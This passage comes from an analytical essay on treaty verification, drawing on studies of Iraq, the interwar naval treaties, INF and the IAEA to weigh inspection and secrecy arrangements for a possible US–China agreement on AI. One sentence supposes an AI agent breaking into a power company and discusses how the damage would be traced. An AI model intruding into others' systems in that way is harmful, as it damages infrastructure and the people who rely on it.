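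Engineers may be able to reduce the problem. Baker and colleagues describe devices that both sides would inspect and then attach to the cables between AI chips. A device would compare the traffic with the work the operator had declared, and report only whether they matched. Other sensors could measure electricity use to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Some versions could be fitted to existing chips. But much of this equipment does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round it until research has advanced a good deal.

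### Palaces, battleships and mobile missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. The most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. American officials concluded it was hiding weapons. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mostly protecting himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

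The trade-off explains Iraq's behaviour well. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. This is harder to accept, because a government that wants to remove another country's ruler may not be satisfied with proof that he has disarmed.

The period between the world wars offers better evidence, because the same governments reached different conclusions about different weapons. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships for over a decade without any inspections, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. No agreement on air or land forces followed. Limits on them would have needed inspectors, since a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription could fill an army quickly. Britain did not want inspectors, because its stocks of war material had run so low that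 the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen this, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The third period is the Cold War, when officials stated the problem openly. In a 1951 report, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would catch more Soviet concealment but also reveal more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded a few years later, a difference Coe and Vaynman attribute to the development of spy satellites.

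The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. It later proposed a narrower arrangement, which became the monitoring at Votkinsk and revealed far less. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

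That last detail doesn't fit the theory well. Soviet missiles were no less secret in 1987 than in 1983, but the Soviet leadership had changed its view of the danger. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, a change of leader can change it, and domestic politics matters more than the model suggests. New START raises a similar difficulty, since in 2022 Russia blocked inspections it had accepted for years. The war in Ukraine may have made a look inside a bomber base more valuable, but Russia gave a different reason.

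### When states hand the work to an agency

Inspectors who work for neither government can meet both requirements if they see everything and report only whether the host has complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides must then trust the inspection agency to report what it finds and to keep spies out. Iraq had good reason to think the UN had failed to keep spies out.

Dai (2002) argues in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that whether governments will pay for a monitoring agency depends on who suffers from a breach. If the victims notice the harm and can tell who caused it, they will do much of the monitoring for free. If their governments also want to protect them, they will take up the victims' complaints.

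| | Victims can easily detect a breach | Victims cannot easily detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Their governments want to protect them** | Victims complain and governments pursue the case, as in world trade | A treaty body does the monitoring, as with the IMF and nuclear non-proliferation |
| **Their governments do not** | Victims and campaign groups, as in human rights | Campaign groups, as under some environmental treaties |

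States give the IAEA money and inspectors because they may not notice another country's secret nuclear weapons programme until it tests a weapon. The world trade system acts on breaches only when a government files a complaint, because exporters know at once when a foreign customs office turns their goods away.

Dai is mainly interested in treaties with many members. If each of a hundred states had to inspect all the others, they would have to arrange 9,900 sets of inspections, and an agency would plainly be cheaper. Two states need only two sets, so cost gives them less reason to create an agency. This fits the American and Soviet preference for national inspectors, but it doesn't explain why Argentina and Brazil set up an agency, which they did for diplomatic reasons.

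The theory's implications for AI depend on the danger. A secret training run harms nobody at first and leaves no visible trace, so it falls into the same category as the bomb programme. If an AI agent breaks into a power company, the company will notice the harm but may not know whose agent caused it. The company can't act as a monitor without knowing the source, so a central body would still be useful for tracing the agent.

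Dai also warns against copying monitoring arrangements from one kind of treaty to another. Some writers wanted environmental treaties to adopt the inspections used in nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, without asking whether governments had the same reasons to pay for them. The designers of AI treaties borrow from the same two models. Dai's cases are brief illustrations chosen for their range, so they show that her theory is plausible but don't prove it. She also doesn't claim that the arrangements states choose catch the most cheating.

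### Secrets an agency can keep

A monitoring body often depends on intelligence that only one member has. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* calls the resulting problem a disclosure dilemma. A government that reveals its intelligence can expose a violator, but it also shows everyone it is watching how it gathers that intelligence. During the wars in Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of sites where Serbian forces had buried their victims. Serbian leaders learned from this what could be seen from the air, and had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

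Governments weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing intelligence differently from case to case. In 1962 the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won wide support. Carnegie and Carson quote a complaint in a 1963 American memo that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled the United States about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They recognised that publicity would help other countries act against Pakistan, but kept the information to themselves.

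Removing the sensitive details from intelligence seldom helps, because a rival's accusation is easy to dismiss without the evidence. Carnegie and Carson propose an organisation that can receive the evidence, check it and announce only its conclusion. After the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material, the United States, which had been reluctant to share its intelligence, passed on some that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for handling secrets.

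Carnegie and Carson (2020) present statistical evidence on nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Proliferation*, a chapter of the same book, using new data on intelligence that states gave to the IAEA. They find that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The first result is easier to believe because it follows directly from what governments say they worry about. It is difficult to attribute the fall in suspected facilities to better secrecy because many other things affect how many countries try to build a bomb, including better inspections and changes in a country's politics.

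A confidential agency gives its best-informed members influence over which countries it examines. They can share what they know about an enemy and withhold what they know about a friend, and nobody outside will notice the omission. An agency that received tips only from Washington could be completely honest and still examine only the countries Washington wanted examined.

The finding also does not apply well to a body with two members. The IAEA can hear evidence from one state about another without telling the accused state where it came from. In a consultative commission, each delegation hears everything the other says. The US–China draft has the same problem, because its technical body may not withhold anything from either government. If the research is right, both governments would withhold their best evidence. A small secretariat that could check a tip without revealing its source would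 get more evidence from them, provided they believed its staff would not leak.

### Publicity and the right to be heard

Secrecy may help get governments to talk, but outsiders still need a reason to believe the result. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) argue that an international body cannot earn the right to be obeyed merely by answering to the states that created it. They argue that outsiders need enough reliable information, in a form they can use, to judge whether the body is doing its job, and a way to challenge the standards by which it judges itself. They give an important role to independent groups that can interpret the information for everyone else.

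Practical evidence supports their view. Human rights treaties mostly rely on governments to report on themselves, and a UN survey in 1992 found that nearly all of the 164 states that had joined the main conventions were late with at least one report. The International Labour Organization, where workers and employers have seats beside governments, has one of the best reporting records of any treaty body. Dai also writes that Japan's first report to the UN Human Rights Committee, in 1980, was too vague to be useful. Before Japan submitted its second, in 1987, twelve Japanese groups had obtained copies and published their own versions.

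Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations may also weaken a set of rules, because it shows how common cheating is and makes each state more afraid of cheating by others. The American quarrel over Soviet compliance in the 1980s partly fits this pattern. The argument gives enforcers a reason to choose carefully what they expose, but it also suits any government that wants to avoid embarrassment.

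The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different information. The public needs to know how many inspections took place, how many the host refused and what rules the inspectors applied. A monitoring body can publish all of this without revealing the sources, coordinates or designs that governments need to protect.

Affected people may also want a chance to speak, which a published report does not give them. The United States and Canada provided for this in their Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909, which created the International Joint Commission and requires it to give all interested parties a convenient opportunity to be heard. Each government appoints three of the commission's six members. The commission rules on some dams and other works that change water levels across the border, and it investigates questions the governments refer to it.

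In 1975 Canada and the United States asked the International Joint Commission about the Garrison Diversion, an irrigation project in North Dakota that would have sent water from the Missouri into rivers flowing north to Manitoba. Canadians feared that foreign fish and parasites in the water would ruin the fishery on Lake Winnipeg. The commission appointed a board of specialists from both countries and held public hearings on both sides of the border, so people whose living depended on the lake could question another country's project. In 1977 it recommended against building the parts that would affect Canada. The recommendation did not bind the United States, but it was hard to dismiss as a Canadian complaint because American and Canadian commissioners made it together.

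Much of this would not work for weapons. Anyone may read a study of fish, and the commission could not show a villager beside a missile base its evidence. She also does not know what is inside the canisters, whereas a fisherman knows things about the lake that a specialist does not. The two governments in the lake case were also allies who had asked for the inquiry. A hearing could still address the effects of the monitoring itself. The people of Magna could have asked where the Soviet inspectors would live, and AI researchers could object to rules on interviews and banned topics, without anyone disclosing a secret.

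### Support for a treaty and belief in its inspectors

None of these studies measures what ordinary people think. Opinion surveys can, but a person may support a treaty and distrust the body that monitors it, or the reverse, so a survey's wording determines whether it measures support for the treaty or trust in the body. The 1987 American survey on the INF Treaty, for example, measured only support for the treaty.

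A survey experiment can isolate the effect of one feature of a monitoring body. Suppose 2,000 people read about a US–China inspection agency for AI, and half of them, chosen at random, also read that it will publish the number of inspections and refusals each year. If 55 per cent of those who read about publication support the agency, compared with 50 per cent of the rest, the promise to publish probably made the difference. The margin is narrow, though, because chance alone quite often produces gaps of up to about four points between groups of this size.

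Wording matters even more when a poll concerns two rivals. Americans who support sending inspectors to Shanghai may object to Chinese inspectors in Texas, so a fair question has to mention both. Pollsters would also have to choose between the terms "AI" and "super intelligence", and the two governments have not settled on one. Some Chinese respondents may be unwilling to tell a stranger that they disagree with their government, so higher reported trust in China would not necessarily mean that people there trust monitoring more.

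The largest gap is between an agency people imagine and one that exists. Survey respondents judge a written description. They have no record to go by, and they have not heard a senator call the inspectors spies or watched a party leader reject the witnesses. Someone polled about New START's commission in 2010 would have been rating a planned body, without knowing that it would later stop meeting. Opinions also change with experience in ways that nobody could have reported beforehand, as Senator Hatch's did in Utah and Brian Rowan's did in Belfast.

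A better test would be to ask the same people the same questions before a body starts work, after its first year, and again after its first public dispute. The questions would cover whether people believe a particular finding, since they can approve of inspections in general and still doubt a specific result. The proposed US–China work on testing AI models would be an easy place to begin, because pollsters could ask the first round of questions before either government had anything to defend.
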